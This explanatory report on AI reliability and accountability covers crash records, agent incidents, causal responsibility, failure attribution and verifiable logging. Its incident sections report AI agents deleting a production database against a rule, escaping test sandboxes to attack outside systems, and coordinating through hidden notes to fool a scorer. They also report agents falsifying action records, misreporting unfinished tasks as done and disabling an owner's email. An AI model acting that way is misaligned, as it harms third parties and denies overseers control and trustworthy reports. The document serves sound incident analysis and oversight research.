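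New conditions matter because the failure rate p is an average over the inputs the agent has received. Suppose an agent mishandles every invoice in a foreign currency, but only one invoice in 100,000 has been foreign. It then has about a 90% chance of processing 10,000 invoices without a failure. If the company opens a branch abroad and a tenth of its invoices become foreign, the agent will fail on one invoice in ten. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send only foreign invoices, and the agent will fail on all of them, however well it handles ordinary ones.

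Researchers on software reliability applied the same reasoning to flight-control software in the early 1990s. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The researchers also calculated that a system known only to have run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They concluded that confidence in such low failure rates has to come partly from knowledge of how the software works. Learned components provide less of that knowledge because they have no written reasoning to review.

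### A record of 271 million driverless miles

An operating record can support less extreme claims. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. About three of their crashes caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes.

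The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo takes data on their crashes from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that US regulators require from driverless-car operators, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected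 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169.

In three of the five areas, Waymo had no serious crashes, so its dashboard shows a 100% reduction there. The 3/n rule gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the true serious-crash rate in each of those areas.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Upper limit on Waymo's serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers' serious crashes per million miles |
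|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is long enough to show a clear advantage over human drivers in avoiding serious crashes, and its record in Austin is barely long enough. Its cars have had no serious crashes in Atlanta so far, but the record there is too short to rule out that they are worse than human drivers.

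Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would only be enough to rule out a rate above 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all US roads. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it publishes the data outsiders need to repeat it. The total is weak evidence about the next version of the software because it combines miles driven by successive versions, and about driving in snow because all five areas have mild winters.

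### The Uber test car in Tempe

Investigators start from a single failure and work back to its causes. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault, had the car's log and a video of the person in the driver's seat. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events.

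The car was travelling at 45 mph when its system detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. At that speed a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, but it can stop in about 25 metres with the brakes from the earlier example of the car and the wall. The system never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It kept changing its label for her, and according to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, which erased the evidence that she was moving into the car's lane. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

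By then the car could no longer avoid the woman, but hard braking could have made the impact less severe. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking in that situation and left it to the operator to act. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the unit had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

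The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

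Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is a good sign, but the engineers knew about this case when they changed the software, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle an unfamiliar one.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No public body investigated, so the evidence is mainly the accounts of two companies that each had a reason to blame the other's product or practices.

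The founder, Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

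The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them with the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab confirms most of this but disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind too easy to choose. He adds that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway had recovered all the data by the time he wrote.

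According to both accounts, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to direct requests too. The delay applies whatever the reason for the deletion, so it protects equally well against mistakes by agents and engineers.

Railway already knew about the gap before the PocketOS deletion. On April 13, eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong production volume by the same route. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban asked whether the data could be recovered, and an employee replied that the undo period applied only to deletions made through the website. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved.

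PocketOS had instructed its agent not to take destructive actions unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent quoted such a rule and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the action, so the agent's reply doesn't reliably show the cause. The deletion is good evidence, however, that a written instruction to a model does not block actions the way a runtime check can.

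Early versions of a story can persist in incident databases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. The AI Incident Database's entry, based on three press reports, records that Railway helped recover the data.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

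In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability, and had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use to see what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have internet access.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the trouble started in May, when some agents in training had tasks they could not complete because they could not access the necessary files. They began leaving one another notes in a shared service meant for installing software, and by May 26 some had used that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

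On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after the shared service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and allowed testing to resume on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

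Between July 10 and 13, agents used login details that other people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own test until July 20. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

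The explanation of the agents' aim changed as investigators read more of the traces. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI then gave six days of access to two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. The agents had already worked out the expected answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

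Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their failures were not independent, because one agent set up the board, others found it, and discoveries spread from run to run. The 3/n rule would be useless here, since a thousand clean runs without a message board are no basis for predicting what happens once one exists.

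METR describes the weaknesses of its own investigation at length. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately falsified records of actions, although all the falsifications METR found were small experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR states that it noted in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions.

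OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. In a test it designed itself after the incident, the company also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

### Anthropic's four incidents

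OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had ended in unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

All four happened in exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed.

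- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
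- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic found that nobody had monitored the runs as they happened or checked that the test machines were cut off from the internet, and that the prompt did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions themselves.

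In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had treated the internet as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasoning and that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training.

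Anthropic believes that none of these four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended, rather than left with an open connection. But a model under test can also reach outside systems without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

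Anthropic later tried runtime checks on the transcripts. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents from the July report, and the monitor built into its coding tool would have blocked two of them. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

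### Agents of Chaos

Researchers can also study failures by setting up a live environment instead of waiting for an accident. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 study of six agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, for example by impersonating their owners.

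In one of the eleven case studies, someone wanted an agent to keep an email confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its entire email client. This left the owner without the agent's email, and the agent had not properly verified that the secret was gone. In several other cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not. A failure rate based on the agents' own reports would have counted those runs as successes.

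The researchers also describe unsuccessful attempts, such as one in which an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. The study shows that the agents' failures can happen under realistic conditions, and one example is enough to show this. It was not designed to estimate how often they happen, since the participants were looking for failures and the researchers chose which cases to present. The agents also acted less autonomously than their permissions allowed. People started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling software meant to let the agents work alone often broke down.

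### Causes across the cases

| Case | What the learned component did wrong | What allowed it to cause harm | Problem with the task or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Never recognised the pedestrian | Emergency braking was unavailable and the operator was not watching | None identified |
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | A token with too much access and no delay on deletion | The agent broke a written rule |
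| OpenAI | Tried to cheat the test and attacked outsiders | A shared service that led to the internet | Many tasks were impossible |
| Anthropic | Discounted signs that its targets were real, or that they were off limits | An open internet connection | The prompt was wrong about the internet and set no limits on targets |
| Agents of Chaos (email) | Disabled its email client to protect one message | Unrestricted control of its machine | The agent lacked the tool it needed |

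Excessive permissions or an open path to the outside world contributed to all four cases involving agents. In the Uber case, Uber had removed existing protections. Deployers and testers can correct these conditions without understanding the model, which is a practical reason to address them first.

Backups were decisive only for PocketOS, since they cannot undo a death or the disclosure of a secret. They let PocketOS recover after a few days of disruption instead of losing its data permanently, and recovery would have been faster if they had been independent of the volume and easy to find.

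Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were more clues that nobody had authorized the attack. But the agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite a clear rule against destructive actions.

The learned component made a mistake in every case, partly because a report on automated decisions is unlikely to include accidents in which the automation worked well. Readers also cannot rank the causes from the table, because most of these events needed several conditions at once, and removing any one of them might have prevented the harm. An investigator therefore has some choice about which cause to emphasise, and a company may prefer the one that is cheapest to fix or that lies with somebody else. Anthropic's change of view between July and September shows how much the emphasis can shift even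 when the events are the same.

### How common such harm is

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities to fail. Waymo has both because regulators require crash reports and the cars record their mileage. For coding agents, the equivalent would be how often an agent had access to a production system and how often it caused damage, along with the same figures for human engineers.

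Anthropic came closest to providing such a count. Its first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but did not cover the fourth incident. The company then extended its search to 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and found no further cases of similar severity. Those transcripts come mostly from testing and training and include many tasks that give a model no occasion to attack anything, so dividing seven harmful runs by 481 million would give a reassuringly low rate that means little. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern.

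Public cases are also a biased sample, because somebody has to notice the harm, identify the cause and decide to publish it. 6abc reported that Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views. Eleven days before that incident, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume by the same route. Railway's staff replied once, and the support system then automatically marked the thread as solved.

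## Tracing a harmful action to its cause

Before anyone can be held accountable for a harmful action, an investigator has to establish which system acted, what input it received, on whose authority it acted, and what would have prevented the harm. Good records can establish the first three but not the fourth, which concerns something that did not happen. A log may contain an agent's deletion command and a manager's grant of permission, but not what the agent would have done if the manager had refused. To work that out, the investigator needs a model of how the events depend on one another.

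### Two agents, one deletion

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test, under which an event is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a company runs two clean-up agents, A and B, and both wrongly conclude that a customer's archive has expired. Each issues a command to delete it, and either command alone would have been enough. Removing just one command would not have prevented the deletion, so neither command counts as a cause under this test.

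Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on it. The definition describes a situation with variables and equations. Here A is 1 if agent A issues the command and 0 if it doesn't, B does the same for agent B, and D is 1 if the archive disappears. The equation is D = max(A, B). Slightly simplified, an event is a cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

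1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. The other variables have some setting under which the harm depends on the event. With that setting, the harm occurs if the event does and not otherwise.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so "A issued the command and it was raining" does not qualify.

If we set B to 0, the archive disappears when A is 1 and remains when A is 0. A's command is therefore a cause, and so is B's by the same argument.

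Chockler and Halpern then assign each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the harm depends on that cause. We had to change one variable, so each command gets 1/2. A cause that passes the but-for test needs no changes and gets 1. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that in experiments this measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assign responsibility to members of a group.

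If ten agents had issued the command, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. But if all ten had acted on the same faulty instruction, whoever wrote it would have a degree of 1, because the archive would have survived without it. A deployer therefore can't dilute responsibility for a faulty instruction by running more agents.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the definition so that an investigator can hold other variables only at the values they actually had. B was actually 1, so we can no longer hold it at 0, and A's command alone is not a cause. The cause is now the pair of commands, so both versions of the definition implicate both agents. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but notes dozens of attempts to improve on them.

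### When one command arrives first

Now suppose A's command arrives half a second before B's and deletes the archive, so there is nothing left for B's command to delete. Most people would say A caused the loss, but A and B are interchangeable in the equation D = max(A, B). Halpern fixes this by adding variables for the intermediate events, one for whether A's command removes the archive and one for whether B's does. B's command can remove it only if B issues the command and A's has not already worked.

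In reality B's command removed nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and take away A's command, the archive survives, so A's command is a cause. No fact we can hold fixed makes the loss depend on B's command, so B's command is not a cause and its degree of responsibility is 0.

A's degree is less clear. It is 1 if we accept a scenario in which the archive is intact, B orders its deletion and nothing happens, but Chockler and Halpern concede that such a scenario may be unreasonable. If we exclude it, we have to suppose that B never issued the command. That is one change, so A's degree falls to 1/2.

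The verdict on B thus depends only on which request the storage server carried out. A log of the agents' commands doesn't record this, so the investigator also needs the server's replies.

### A deletion with three necessary conditions

Most of the incidents described earlier were different because the harm required several conditions together. Suppose the archive disappears only if an agent proposes the deletion, the agent's credentials permit it, and the program has no approval step. The PocketOS deletion was roughly like this. Changing any one of the three conditions would save the archive, so each passes the but-for test. Halpern proves that anything that passes this test is a cause under every version of the definition.

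Each of the three conditions has a degree of responsibility of 1. Because the degrees add up to 3, they are not shares of a whole, and a court could not use them to divide damages. The analysis identifies three places where somebody could have prevented the loss, but it does not determine who is to blame. It also assumes that, if there had been an approval step, the person responsible for it would have refused approval and saved the archive. If that person approves everything unread, the missing step was not a cause.

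Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose an engineer issues a credential, believing there is a 10% chance that it permits deletion and that an agent will use it to destroy an archive. Her responsibility would be 1 in that situation and 0 otherwise, so her degree of blame is 0.1. If the possibility never occurred to her, her degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that, because the documentation mentioned the risk, the calculation should use what she ought to have known. The measure leaves out intentions and alternative courses of action, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgements.

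Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule that places responsibility on whoever accepts a request rather than whoever makes it. The model's provider is responsible for responding to the prompt, the program around the model for acting on the response, and the storage service for allowing access. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. This rule is a convention added to the causal facts, since the equations give no reason to choose the receiver over the sender. Burgess expects that complicated cases are more likely to end in a compromise among several parties than with a single culprit.

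### Finding the responsible step in failed runs

In practice, an investigator has to find the cause in a long log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer questions using the web and files. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the attempts, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps each.

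Each run's label identifies its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours assigning the labels and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them. They judged what a correction would have achieved and did not rerun the systems to check.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step found the exact step most often, with an accuracy of 14.2%, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. The aggregated results were more useful, because all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. That would help a developer decide what to fix, but not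 someone accused over a particular run.

Results had improved considerably by October 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In each column, the 2025 row shows the best result from the three methods, for judges that did not know the right answer to the team's question.

| Judge | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
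| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 51.1 | 16.6 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o with EMFA, 2026 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called EMFA. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back to the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model then predicts which repair would have prevented the failure. On the Magentic-One runs, EMFA found the exact step in about two more of the 58 logs than the best earlier method, a lead of 3.45 percentage points.

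The Claude figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used prompting alone. They are percentages of only 63 and 28 logs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is one log. The best judges miss the exact step in about half of the short runs and about six in ten of the long ones.

Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When records each agent's output but not its input, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this prevents developers from reliably identifying the cause in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full traces, including every agent's input, tool replies and the system configuration. Judges given the correct answer to the task identified the responsible agent in 65.9%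 of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configuration, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Being able to rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

Training a model for the task also helps. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model together with the software around it. On TraceElephant, the model beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14 percentage points at identifying the responsible agent.

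The two benchmarks can attribute the same failure to different agents. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3, and a checking agent fails to catch it at step 5. Under Who&When's definition, the research agent is responsible because correcting step 3 would have prevented the failure. Under TraceElephant's definition, the checking agent is responsible because the team could still have recovered until step 5. Both errors are but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the benchmarks use different conventions to choose between them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has a single correct attribution, and finds that models do well when several reasonable answers count.

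Some failures may have no decisive step that anyone can confirm. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify such a step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Replay is also noisy, because a language model can act differently on the same input. If an unaltered rerun succeeds 40% of the time, a single success after a correction is poor evidence that the correction mattered.

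The same audit compared published results with rules that ignore a log's content. On one part of Who&When, the best result in the original work was worse than always blaming the last step, though some later systems beat such rules by up to a factor of 3.2.

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the failure themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The cause is known, but an inserted error may look unnatural. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that give the error away. On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors but worse on the natural ones, which are the kind an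 investigator would face.

### Records that make tracing possible

Full traces are useful as evidence only if nobody could have secretly changed them. A tamper-evident log relies on hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if somebody alters entry 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later entry. That would change the latest hash, and an outsider with a copy of the old one would notice.

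This protects log entries after the program has written them. It cannot reveal an event that the program never recorded or an entry that was false when written. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident falsified records of their own actions, so the code that writes the log has to be outside the agent's control. It should record the request that reached the tool and the tool's reply, rather than the agent's description of them. Runtime checks use these same traces to block actions.

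A complete log may still not show who acted. The agent at PocketOS, for example, used the founder's token. A server can record that such a token was used, but not whether the founder or the agent used it. If every agent has its own identity and credentials, the server can record which of them acted.

A trace must also show whose authority an agent acted under, and delegated credentials can record this. A user has the login system issue the agent a credential instead of giving it her password. The credential states that the agent acts for her, may read and archive files but not delete them, and loses access in an hour. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second receives a narrower credential that names both the first agent and the user. The storage server can then refuse deletion requests, and its log links each request to a person. The credential proves that the user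 delegated access, but not that she wanted each action, because an agent following instructions planted in a web page would present the same valid credential.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents and link an agent's actions to the people behind it. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, unlike the duties to keep logs that some statutes impose.

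### Proving which model ran

A log entry may include a model's name, but the customer usually has only the provider's word that this model produced the output. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model or a lower-precision copy. After an accident, such a substitution could matter a great deal, because the tests and safety evidence may apply only to the advertised version.

A provider can use cryptography to prove which model weights produced an output without disclosing them. It first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that reveals nothing useful about them but prevents the provider from later claiming that it had used different ones. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces an outsider that a calculation with the committed weights produced the output.

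The proposal to use these tools for accountability is older than today's language models. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued that publishing an agency's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding it to account. Outsiders may not understand the code, and they cannot tell whether the agency ran it. The agency could instead commit to its decision rule in advance and then prove, for each applicant, that this rule produced the decision. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed the rule beforehand and applied it to everyone. One of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery, in which losing applicants cannot check that the draw was random. For a lottery, the agency also has to commit to the source of its random numbers, or it could repeat the draw until it liked the result.

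Such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a language model into its layers and proves separately that each layer turned its input into its output using the committed weights. The verifier also checks that the commitment to each layer's output matches the commitment to the next layer's input, so the provider cannot swap in other numbers between layers. *NanoZK* replaces functions that are hard to prove, such as exponentials, with lookup tables of 65,536 entries, which barely changed the accuracy of the models tested.

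The largest complete layer Wang measured was 128 numbers wide, and proving it took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2-Small has 12 layers, each 768 wide. For that model, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor. Proving one pass would take 14 minutes if the layers were proved one after another, or about 2 minutes with 12 processors. A language model normally makes one pass for every token it writes, and current models are far larger than GPT-2-Small. Wang therefore proposes the method for audits, spot checks and high-stakes decisions that can wait, not for live conversation. The proofs are small, about 83 KB for the whole model. An auditor can save effort by checking only the most sensitive layers, but then a provider might cheat in the others.

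Such a proof shows which procedure ran, but not whether the decision was right. If a model wrongly marks an archive as expired, the proof will still be valid. NanoZK also doesn't cover how the developer trained the model or whether somebody fed it a deceptive input. The proof doesn't cover anything after the model's output, so the code that turns the output into a deletion needs its own records.

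### The model's own explanation

The PocketOS agent's explanation for the deletion was weak evidence, partly because such an explanation comes from a new run of the model. Unless the program saved the earlier run's internal calculations, the model has no more access to them than a person reading the trace.

A model's written answer can also differ from the information in its internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small models reading Who&When logs. When prompted, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. The probe learned from the benchmark's labels and may have picked up some of its cues, so the model may not have had all the knowledge that the gap suggests. The models were also judging other systems' failures rather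 than explaining their own actions. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a model's statement as a readout of its internal state.

An investigator can test an agent's explanation by experiment. Suppose an agent deleted an archive and its explanation was that the archive was labeled "expired". The investigator removes the label, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the same version of the model 20 times in an isolated copy of the system. If the agent still deletes the archive in 19 of the 20 runs, the label was probably not the reason.

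## Moral responsibility and experiments on blame and supervision

A trace can show that a deletion happened partly because a manager granted permission, but it can't show whether the manager deserves blame. Some philosophers think that nobody deserves blame for some of what learning machines do. Psychologists study whom people actually blame. Even if a survey finds that most people blame the user, it doesn't establish that the user deserves it.

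### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument dates from 2004 and Matthias's *The responsibility gap*. It starts with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house with a candle, we blame him, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Each answers for what he could control. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

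1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it meets in use, so its developer can neither predict it nor fully check it beforehand.
3. The operator often can't supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, has better information, or works where no expert is available.
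4. For some harms, therefore, neither of them meets the conditions for blame.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may have proved that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but errors are part of how the system learns. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

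### How well the premises hold

The first premise is plausible only if it doesn't require too much foresight. Foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough. We blame a dog's owner who knew the dog was aggressive and let it run loose, even though the owner couldn't know which child it would bite or when. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because a figure such as "97% of elevators perform almost optimally" doesn't guarantee how a particular elevator will perform. But a manufacturer who knows that 3% perform worse knows enough to take precautions.

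The second premise conflates prediction with control. A manufacturer who can't predict what the elevator will learn can still use ordinary code to send a car to any call that has waited five minutes. The premise also fits some current systems less well than the ones Matthias had in mind. The ACAS Xu networks don't learn in flight, so a developer can at least test the exact version that will fly.

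Developers can more plausibly plead ignorance when a kind of behaviour is new. Before May 2026, OpenAI may have had little reason to expect that its agents would leave one another notes and find a way onto the internet, but by July it had seen them do both.

On the third premise, Matthias counts supervision as impossible if it costs too much. But a company that finds supervision too expensive has made a choice that we can judge, and it may be a good one. For example, Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, where insisting on expert supervision would leave patients with no diagnosis.

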